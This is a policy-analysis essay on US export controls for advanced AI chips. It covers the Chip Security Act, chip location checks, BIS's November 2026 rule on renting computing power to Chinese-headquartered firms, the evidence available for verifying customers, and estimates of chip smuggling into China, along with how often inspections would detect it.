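Proposals to require location checks by law predate Nvidia's software. In spring 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, planned a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules for location checks. Sources also told Reuters that Google already tracked its own AI chips in its data centers. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with Foster among its sponsors.

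The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must show, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to "destinations of concern". Delay checks suit that purpose well, because distinguishing Malaysia from China is much easier than confirming that a chip is in its approved building.

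Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce could rely on facility inspections or company statements instead of delay checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The act would also require companies to notify Commerce if a chip turned up somewhere other than the location on its license application, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* explains. If Commerce relied only on company statements, the law would mostly add another self-reporting requirement.

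In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee version mentions only "periodic" audits and argues that they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the alleged relabeling of replicas before a Commerce inspection supports the point. Commerce could require random or short-notice audits in its rules without a change to the bill.

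By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The Megaspeed affair then increased support for the bills. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one needed to include them. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the act was close to passage but not yet law.

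### The dispute over feasibility, security and privacy

Supporters of location checks mainly argue that the United States cannot enforce limits on chips it cannot find. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reported. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that reliable checks would let Washington export more chips, because it could be more confident about where they went.

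The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' questions about his account. Nvidia's own software is better evidence than this account, and it makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is still a fair criticism, because checking 100,000 chips whose owners cooperate does not show that the system works against owners who want to cheat.

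Nvidia has also campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the act "explicitly forbids" such features. But the passage it quotes only prevents the act from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. It does not ban those mechanisms. Still, a delay check doesn't need to be able to shut down a chip, and Congress could easily add a ban.

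Worry about backdoors has already affected diplomacy over chip sales. Nellis and Martina reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had called Nvidia in for questioning after American politicians demanded location checks. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and software experts said the company could build the checks without weakening security. The experts seem right about a small program that only signs numbers, but any program that answers messages from outside needs careful review. An independent review of the code would probably reassure foreign buyers more than a promise from Nvidia or the US government.

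An interviewee in AI Frontiers argues that location verification would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". This is true of a check that only measures delay, but Fleet Intelligence also collects telemetry, which can reveal more about how an operator runs its machines. A company that accepts a location check might reasonably object to sending that telemetry to its supplier.

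Future chips could reveal even less about their location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its own distance from a landmark server, possibly without identifying itself, and proves only that it is in an allowed area. This would suit a host government that didn't want an American company to keep a map of its data centers. The chip's key would need strong physical protection.

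Host countries have reason to care about who runs the servers as well as what data the servers collect. A Malaysian operator has to trust servers that Nvidia controls, and BIS has to trust that nobody has tampered with a server abroad. Placing servers in several countries under different operators would let each side compare the results. Unequal treatment may be harder to resolve, because Nvidia's requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia can impose it by contract without Malaysia's consent, but operators would have more reason to welcome it if BIS offered faster licensing to those whose chips responded reliably to the checks.

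## Checking who rents the computing power, 2024 to November 2026

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Jakarta, and an inspector can read its serial number, but neither shows whose programs it is running. Until November 2026, US law gave operators little reason to find out. BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export, so a Chinese company could openly rent chips abroad that no one could sell to it without a license. On November 19, 2026, BIS began to require a license for chips in data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies, so compliance now depends on who the customers are.

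### 2,304 chips in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, rented Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of the deal. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California server maker, which sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat had them at its Jakarta site by October 2025.

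Aivres also found the customer, and Indosat made the purchase only after INF had signed a contract. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Indosat was not a Chinese company, shipments to Indonesia generally needed no license at the time, and INF was not on the Entity List. If INF had bought the same racks for its own data hall in Jakarta, the seller would have needed a license, although INF could have run the same programs on them.

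A BIS officer who visited Indosat would have found the right racks at the right address, held by the company that bought them. Nobody would have needed to hide INF's role, because the contract named it, but the contract might not have shown everyone who used the chips. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and the university reportedly had representatives at the negotiations. INF says it does no research with military applications.

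Aivres does not disclose its ownership structure, but PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres' parent company. That stake would not by itself have made Aivres a Chinese-headquartered company under the US rules. INF, a Chinese company, used the chips, but they stayed in Jakarta. PC Gamer incorrectly describes them as having made their way to China.

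Other plans are much larger. The Decoder, also citing the Journal, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, intends to use around 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. These chips would also stay in Malaysia.

### Why renting was not an export

BIS's old position came from a letter about a much earlier kind of cloud computing. In October 2008 a provider asked whether selling computing power over a network fell under the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered in January that it did not, because the provider was not sending the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality and was not the exporter of whatever the customer computed and took away.

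Under the opinion, sending the customer controlled software or non-public technical instructions could still be an export. Americans also could not knowingly provide a service that directly helped a missile program in a Country Group D:4 country, or a chemical or biological weapons program anywhere. But this restriction applied only if the provider knew about the weapons work, and the provider in the letter said it could not see which programs its customers ran.

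Lawyers at Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that BIS's early opinions made the user of a cloud service, rather than the provider, responsible for compliance. Providers therefore had little reason under export law to collect the information a verifier would now want, such as who ultimately owns a customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. Under the opinion, software was not exported if a foreign customer used it on an American server without downloading it. DeButts (2014) called this the third opinion in a series and thought it completed the guidance on how cloud companies could legally serve foreigners.

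Before November 2026, BIS limited remote access only through the terms it set for particular buyers, such as validated data centers. An operator like Indosat, which needed neither a license nor validated status, had accepted no such terms.

### The May 2026 guidance

BIS first had to clear up a related problem concerning Chinese companies that bought chips for use outside China. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply such companies, wherever the buyers were located.

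The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful class of chips, into the section of the EAR that contained the new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, and some companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it did. Sellers had therefore needed a license throughout this period to supply these chips to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

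Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month enforcement gap might have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips without licenses, and that Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. Eighteen months looks too long, since BIS announced its non-enforcement policy only a little over a year before the guidance. The officials have the better legal argument, because the 2023 requirement never depended on the worldwide one. But if BIS was still receiving questions a year later, sellers may well have acted as if it did.

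The guidance did not stop the subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur from renting computing power. BIS also let "bona fide" data center operators keep using their chips, but only "until further notice". It did not define "bona fide", so an inspector might have struggled to decide whether an operator whose only customer was Chinese qualified.

### The control of November 19, 2026

BIS kept controlling the hardware and added a restricted use, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips abroad now needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that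 BIS has materially narrowed its 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

The data center can be in any country, including a close US ally, but the control regulates shipments and transfers abroad. It does not appear to apply when a cloud company buys chips in the United States and keeps them there, even if the company rents them to a developer in Beijing.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. Aivres would clearly have met this test in the Jakarta deal, because it introduced the customer. A server maker that sells to a Malaysian operator with forty customers might not meet it if the operator names a local reseller that has a plausible business.

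To keep sellers and operators from avoiding questions about their customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on them. BIS says this includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. The search is wider than the license requirement, which depends on where a company is headquartered. Screening might therefore flag a Singapore company with a one-third Chinese shareholder even if the company doesn't need a license. The operator would still have reason to ask what the shareholder gets for its money.

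The EAR normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled US content. BIS does not apply that exemption here, as Morrison Foerster explains, so an operator cannot avoid the control by having covered chips built into a foreign server.

BIS decides applications case by case, so a license is possible. The new control is partly a way to make operators with a large Chinese customer tell BIS about that customer.

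### Converting 12 million TPP into chips

Computing power becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 performs around 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. The threshold is therefore:

In H100s: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers

In B200s: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 chips, or about 42 eight-chip servers

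In the hypothetical data center with 10,000 H100s, about 7.6 percent of the chips would reach the threshold. The table compares it with three rentals, treating INF's chips as ordinary B200s.

| Rental | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| The Beijing developer in the hypothetical data center | 6,000 H100s | 95 million | 8 |
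| ByteDance's plan in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

TPP measures speed, so the threshold applies to how much processing speed a customer rents at once, not how long the rental lasts. A customer that rents 700 H100s for three years stays below it. One that rents 5,000 for a weekend seems to exceed it, although the first customer gets about 77 times as much computing in total.

A threshold based on computing speed still makes sense if the main worry is training large models. Running at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation above which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model. 10,000 H100s would need about ten months. The threshold leaves room for universities, small businesses and modest experiments,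 but still applies to a cluster well before it is large enough to train a leading model.

A company can divide the work of running a finished model among many small groups of chips. BIS wants to restrict both training and running models, but a per-site threshold suits training better.

BIS's explanation of the rule is also somewhat unclear about whose use counts toward the total, because it refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in the same building. Each firm is far below the threshold, but their combined 1,000 chips exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest, which suggests adding the customers together. That reading is also safer for operators and harder to evade.

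### Linked sites, later customers and the 90-day deadline

A company could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of several sites, so BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with three buildings in Johor on one fast network would probably have to count them together, but three operators in three countries, each with its own systems, probably would not.

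Inspectors cannot easily tell from a walk-through whether two buildings are linked. A cable between them does not prove that they work as one, and an operator can change the settings that connect them without touching the cable. Inspectors would need the network configuration, preferably with records of past changes. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects of industry comments.

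The control also covers a change of customers after delivery. Suppose an operator in Thailand receives 2,000 H100s to serve local banks. A year later the banks leave, and a Chinese developer starts using the chips. The chips stay in place under the same operator, but the change in use counts as a transfer under the EAR. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, then needs a license.

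In guidance on its validated end-user program, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognized that different companies may own a data center's building, own the chips, guard them, manage the logins and use the computing power. The company that manages the logins is likely to notice a new customer first, even if another company owns the chips.

Data centers that already provided significant computing power to these customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS must grant the license by then, so an operator that applies on time could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual because it threatens the operator's next delivery instead of declaring the continued rental a violation. BIS may have chosen it because serving an existing customer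 on chips already installed involves no new shipment or change of use to regulate. The threat should deter operators that plan to expand but have little effect on those that already have all the chips they want.

### The exception for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use recommender systems to choose which products or videos to show each person. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it does not consider them the same kind of national security threat. The exemption presumably means that many ordinary Chinese businesses do not need licensed data centers for routine work abroad.

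A verifier must also find out what the customer computes, which is much harder than finding out who the customer is. ByteDance could reasonably need thousands of chips to recommend videos, but The Decoder reports that ByteDance also has more than a dozen AI apps and wants to challenge Google and OpenAI. It could use the same B200s to recommend videos and train a language model on the same day.

An operator might be able to tell recommender systems from language models by how the chips use memory and exchange data, since recommender systems often look up entries in very large tables about users and products. But recommender systems are becoming more like language models, and a customer can encrypt its work with Nvidia's confidential computing feature. A practical compromise would be to reserve some servers for recommendations and have an outside inspector check the software on them. The inspector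 would have less to examine, but the customer would have to reveal some of its code.

### Evidence of who uses the chips

An operator can draw on several kinds of records to prove its compliance. BIS can obtain most of them abroad only through a license condition, the company's consent or the host government.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How BIS can get it abroad | How a customer can defeat it |
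|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | Public company registers, or a request to the host government | It uses a shell company with a local director and an offshore owner |
| Contracts | Who rents which chips, for how long and with what right to resell them | A license condition or the operator's consent | A reseller signs in its own name |
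| Bills and payments | Who pays, how much and from which account | A license condition for invoices, but usually host authorities for bank records | The reseller pays, or several shells split the bill |
| Usage logs | Which accounts used which chips, and when | A license condition or the operator's consent | Shells open separate accounts, or a reseller shares its login |
| Network data | Where users connect from and how much data they move | A license condition or host authorities | It connects through another country or carries the data by hand |
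| Outside audit | Whether the other records agree with each other | A license condition that sets the auditor's scope | It rents through a reseller whose records the auditor cannot open |

Ownership records are the natural place to start, because the legal test depends on where a company has its headquarters. They work well for a company such as INF, which signed under its own name, but less well for a new Singapore company with one director and a holding company in a jurisdiction that keeps its register private. A corporate search alone also can't show that the supposed headquarters is a rented mailbox while all the managers work in Shenzhen. Finding that out requires checking where the staff are and who makes decisions.

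The size of the bill can expose a shell company even when its ownership papers are in order. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 6,000 of them cost about $105 million a year. A reseller founded last spring with three employees could not normally pay that without a large customer or a wealthy parent company. The operator can ask which it has before signing, as a bank would before lending the same amount. BIS can ask too, but a foreign bank will not normally show its account records to a US official without help from the bank's own government.

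Usage logs are the best defense against split orders within one data center. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s through 14 shell companies, about 714 chips each, so that every contract falls below the threshold. Training one model on all 10,000 chips requires them to exchange data constantly, so the operator's internal network would carry heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated customers. Their jobs would probably also start and stop together. If the shell companies rented from 14 unconnected operators instead, no single operator would see the pattern. The developer would then lose most of the benefit for training but could still use the chips to run models.

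Network data can fail to show where a data center's users come from. A user in Beijing can connect through a computer in Singapore, and the data center will record a Singapore address. Some users also do not need to send much data over the network. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the report. In a case like that, the data center's visitor records might be more useful than its network logs.

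Resellers are a problem in almost every row of the table because each record covers only the company that signed it. The operator could require resellers to identify their own customers, impose the same duty on any further reseller and let an auditor check the answers. It could refuse to rent more than 760 H100s to any reseller that declines. A dishonest reseller could still invent a customer, but it would have to fake matching contracts and payments, and an auditor may discover the deception by telephoning the supposed customer.

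### What BIS can demand abroad

BIS has more power over companies in the United States than over foreign ones. It can subpoena Nvidia's sales records or an American cloud company's customer contracts. The cloud company may also hold records about its data centers abroad, so subpoenas cover part of the foreign market.

BIS can refuse to license a foreign operator unless the operator agrees to supply invoices, logs and an audit, and it can treat a false answer as a violation. This is the easiest way to obtain the records in the table, and the November rule requires many more operators to apply for a license.

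It is less useful for an operator that says it has no Chinese customers above the threshold and operates where no other license requirement applies. The EAR require parties to covered transactions to keep records and produce them on request, and BIS would probably apply that duty to a foreign company that received controlled chips. But BIS cannot send officers into an office in Jakarta to copy server logs. If the company refuses to produce its records, BIS can restrict its future purchases or ask the Indonesian police for help.

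BIS may have little leverage over a foreign reseller, which never owned the chips or took delivery of them and may never want to buy any. BIS could put the reseller on the Entity List, but its owners can register another company in a few days. BIS therefore has to put pressure on the operator, which has expensive machines and wants more.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a "logical extension" of its existing rules, since sellers already needed a license to supply chips for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. BIS says the rule brings the protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The argument is persuasive as policy, because INF got the use of 2,304 chips without a license only because another company's name was on the purchase order.

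The disagreement is over the legal status of earlier data centers that served these customers remotely. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about it. If BIS considers some of those deployments already illegal at the time, operators could face penalties for rentals they thought the 2009 opinion allowed.

One possible basis for BIS's view is the May 2026 guidance, which required a license when chips were "for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country. Indosat bought its racks with INF already signed up as the customer, so one could argue that the racks were for INF. The facts also differ from those in the 2009 letter. The provider in that case described scattered machines whose users changed constantly and could not be told apart, while Indosat bought 32 racks with a single named customer in view. BIS had warned the provider that different facts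 might lead to different obligations.

Still, the operators seem to have the stronger case. BIS reasoned in 2009 that the provider sent nothing to the customer, and the same was true in Jakarta. BIS repeated this reasoning in 2014 and left it in place for twelve more years while the rental market grew. It also describes the November restrictions as "new", which suggests that the law did not already impose them. Wiley states that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing this kind of access.

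This dispute could damage the 90-day process. An operator that applies for a license must tell BIS that it has been serving a large Chinese customer. If BIS might treat that as an admission of an old violation, the operator has a reason to end the contract quietly, or to serve the customer through a reseller and not apply. BIS could fix this by promising not to penalize past rentals that operators fully disclose by the deadline, except those involving weapons work or listed companies. BIS would probably get a much better list of who has been renting what, though it would give up a few possible prosecutions.

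### Cloud companies and the doubts about enforcement

Cloud companies have long objected that they cannot see what their customers do, as the provider that wrote to BIS in 2008 did. This is still true of much ordinary cloud work, but the objection is weaker for a company that rents out 760 or more H100s at a time. At $2 an hour per chip, such a contract is worth over $13 million a year, and few companies sign one that large without learning who the other side is. The operator needs to know who the customer is, not what work it is doing, unless the customer relies on the recommender exception.

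When the Journal asked about Chinese customers, Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said every foreign customer, American or Chinese, had to meet the same regulatory requirements. An Indonesian company has no obvious reason of its own to treat them differently. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received their shipments. It has also argued for more lenient controls so that other countries keep buying American chips. Neither Sinha's statement nor Nvidia's covers who used the chips after delivery.

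The rule also raises doubts because it originated in the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's staff will still have to decide which sites are linked and which programs count as recommender systems. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before the release that the rule could help the Commerce Department push back against its critics, which may explain some of the haste.

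BIS's own record is a better reason for skepticism. Its few officers abroad already have little time for each check, and a hidden rental does not appear in the shipping records its specialists search. A mismatch between an operator's chips and its declared customers could reveal such a rental, but BIS has only begun to require these declarations.

BIS is therefore unlikely to find many well-hidden customers. But the biggest known rentals were not well hidden. Reporters traced INF's chips from California to Jakarta, and ByteDance would struggle to keep 36,000 B200s secret from the companies that sell, power and finance them. Those companies now have their own legal or commercial reasons to ask for a license. The rule may therefore substantially reduce large, open rentals even if BIS inspects very few data centers. It will also push some of the remaining demand toward resellers, where the records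 are worst.

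## How much diversion the checks detect

Nobody outside the US government can work out how often end-use checks find diverted AI chips, because BIS doesn't publish how many sites with missing chips officers visited or at how many of those sites they noticed the chips were missing. The nearest public figure comes from the checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when officers rated 38 of 582 completed checks unfavorable, or about 6.5 percent. Those checks covered all kinds of suspicious-looking shipments, not just AI chips.

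Researchers have instead estimated how many chips smugglers take into China. Their figures give a sense of the scale of the problem but very little information about inspections.

### Estimates of chips smuggled into China

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that only hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023). A later CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025), estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

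Grunewald and Fist's model has two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips abroad and pass them to vendors in China. They assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the other, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the vendor route mattered, a 20 percent chance that both did, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong. They then sampled from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of the total number of chips diverted.

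Multiplying out the vendor route shows where the uncertainty comes from:

Low ends: 38 × 17 × 12 ≈ 7,800 chips a year

Middle values: 75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips a year

High ends: 150 × 1,000 × 12 = 1.8 million chips a year

Most of the spread comes from sales per vendor. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of the model's range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist used higher figures because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000 chips or more, and because the largest smugglers may avoid advertising. That is reasonable, but it makes the central figure depend heavily on sales that nobody has observed.

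*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, or about 466,000 actual chips. A B200 counts as more than two H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and blended the results. On the export side, it added up publicly alleged diversions, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up the result to account for unnoticed diversions, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, much as CNAS had, and got about 700,000.

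The estimated total depends heavily on what share of it the alleged cases are assumed to represent. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If they are 25 percent of the total, Epoch AI's median assumption, the total is 600,000. At 10 percent it is 1.5 million, and at 80 percent about 190,000. (Epoch AI gives 80 percent as its upper limit in the main text but 60 percent in a note.) The 25 percent assumption draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because no comparable study of chips exists.

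Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of allegations. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI relies on reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 are not necessarily in China, so the model allows for any number of them, from none to all, having gone there.

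| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria, of the newsletter ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Aqib Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its vendor model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three are wrong in the same direction.

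Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a larger total for China, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch AI excludes those rentals from its smuggling estimate, so ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would not count toward it.

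Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on vendors. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $400,000 per server, the $3.2 billion difference would be 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips. This gap is consistent with smuggling because selling these chips is legal in China, so a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but not Chinese customs. Some of the difference may have other causes. Importers often record where goods were made and exporters where they are going next, so a Malaysian-made server that travels through another port can appear in only one country's figures.

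Researchers who count only the shipments they can identify individually find far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of Juniewicz's $3.2 billion figure. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. It considers its totals almost certainly too low.

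At the other extreme, the short seller Culper Research suggested that smuggling might account for over $43 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal year 2026, according to *The Hater's Guide To Megaspeed* (Zitron 2026). This estimate deserves little weight because short sellers profit when a company's share price falls, and the one-year figure is well above what Epoch AI's central estimate implies for two years.

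### Why prosecutions do not give a detection rate

Six cases on Epoch AI's list have led to criminal charges in the United States or Singapore. They involve about 99,000 chips, or 160,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from the Supermicro case. That is 24 percent of Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents, which could be read as a detection rate.

Dividing the known cases of diversion by Epoch AI's estimated total gives a detection rate close to the 25 percent that Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI built part of that total by dividing known cases by the assumed rate, so the calculation mostly recovers the assumption and is weak evidence of the true rate.

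The 160,000 figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI calculated it from the full $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent on Supermicro's servers, but the servers that prosecutors say reached China and put a value on total only $510 million. Prosecutors also allege that "most" of Company-1's servers went there, so Epoch AI's model counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

Even a correct ratio would measure detection by anyone, by any method, at any time. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can reconstruct two years of earlier shipments from messages and invoices, and all those chips then count as detected, although nobody stopped them. Inspections are supposed to detect diversion sooner. Public charges also lag behind investigations. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 and the public indictment, so investigators may already know about some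 2025 diversions that are missing from the list.

The estimates cover all smuggling into China, including chips that went through shell companies with no data center to inspect. The rate at which BIS finds missing chips in licensed data centers could therefore be much higher or lower than 24 percent.

### What a random sample can find

In principle, a single inspection can be very effective. The formula for finding replica servers, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, works for missing chips too, with *p* as the share missing and *n* as the number of random checks. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 H100s in the hypothetical data center are gone, which is 2 percent. With 150 random checks:

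1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The inspector has a 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip after checking 1.5 percent of the inventory. As a rule of thumb, 95 percent confidence takes about 3 ÷ *p* checks, where *p* is the fraction of chips missing. An inspector therefore needs about 15 checks at a site missing 20 percent of its chips and about 600 at a site missing half a percent.

However, the checks have to be spread across different servers. Chips come in servers of eight, and a smuggler will usually take whole servers. An inspector who checks all 152 chips in 19 servers has therefore made only 19 independent checks, and the chance of finding a gap falls to about 32 percent. Checking 150 different servers at five minutes each takes about twelve and a half hours, or most of two working days, excluding travel.

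If BIS visits a random tenth of sites each year, the chance of catching this operator in a given year drops to a tenth of 95 percent, or 9.5 percent. If the chips stay missing and BIS draws a new sample every year, the chance of catching it within five years is about 39 percent. A front company that closes after six months avoids most of that risk.

These calculations assume that the operator does nothing to prepare. An operator warned of an inspection can replace missing chips before the inspector arrives. Grunewald and Fist describe a case in which a broker rented space in a Malaysian data center for about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, to fool any Nvidia staff who came to inspect. Some weeks later, the chips went to China. A visitor during those weeks could have tested every chip and found nothing wrong. An inspection would also miss diversion by any operator that waits until after the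 visit to move its chips.

Copied serial numbers defeat an inspector who only reads labels. Allen, in *Written Testimony*, to Congress, cites an investigation by The Information which found that smugglers, when told of an inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers they had bought onto other servers. Suppose that the 2 percent of missing chips have stand-ins with copied numbers, and that the inspector recognizes one stand-in out of ten. Then 150 checks have only a 26 percent chance of exposing the operator:

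1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26

Undeclared sites reduce detection further because they can't be selected for inspection. If half of the diverting operators keep their chips at such sites, the yearly detection rate falls from 9.5 percent to about 4.8 percent. If half of the remaining operators use advance notice to fill the gap with borrowed chips, it falls to about 2.4 percent. These shares are invented, but modest evasion is enough to make a 95 percent test very weak.

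Good targeting raises the chance of detection. If trade records or intelligence make BIS five times as likely to visit a diverting site as an average one, that chance rises from the original 9.5 percent to about 48 percent. Choosing which sites to visit probably matters more for BIS than checking another hundred servers at a site.

### What first exposed the known cases

According to the public record, none of the best-known cases of AI chip diversion was first exposed by an end-use check. The table includes INF Tech's rental, which was lawful at the time, to show how an onward rental can be discovered.

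| Case | What first exposed it, as far as is publicly known | What inspections contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Commerce's monitoring for diversion, from an undisclosed source | BIS visited later, and Nvidia's count helped reveal a gap |
| Supermicro and Company-1 | Undisclosed | Supermicro's audit is not known to have exposed anything |
| Singapore's server fraud case | An anonymous tip | None known |
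| The broker's 2,400 H100s | Journalism | Did not stop the diversion |
| Servers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in 2026 | Customs checks | None, because the servers were in transit |
| The 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | Researchers using trade data | None known |
| INF Tech's rental in Jakarta | Journalism | None known |

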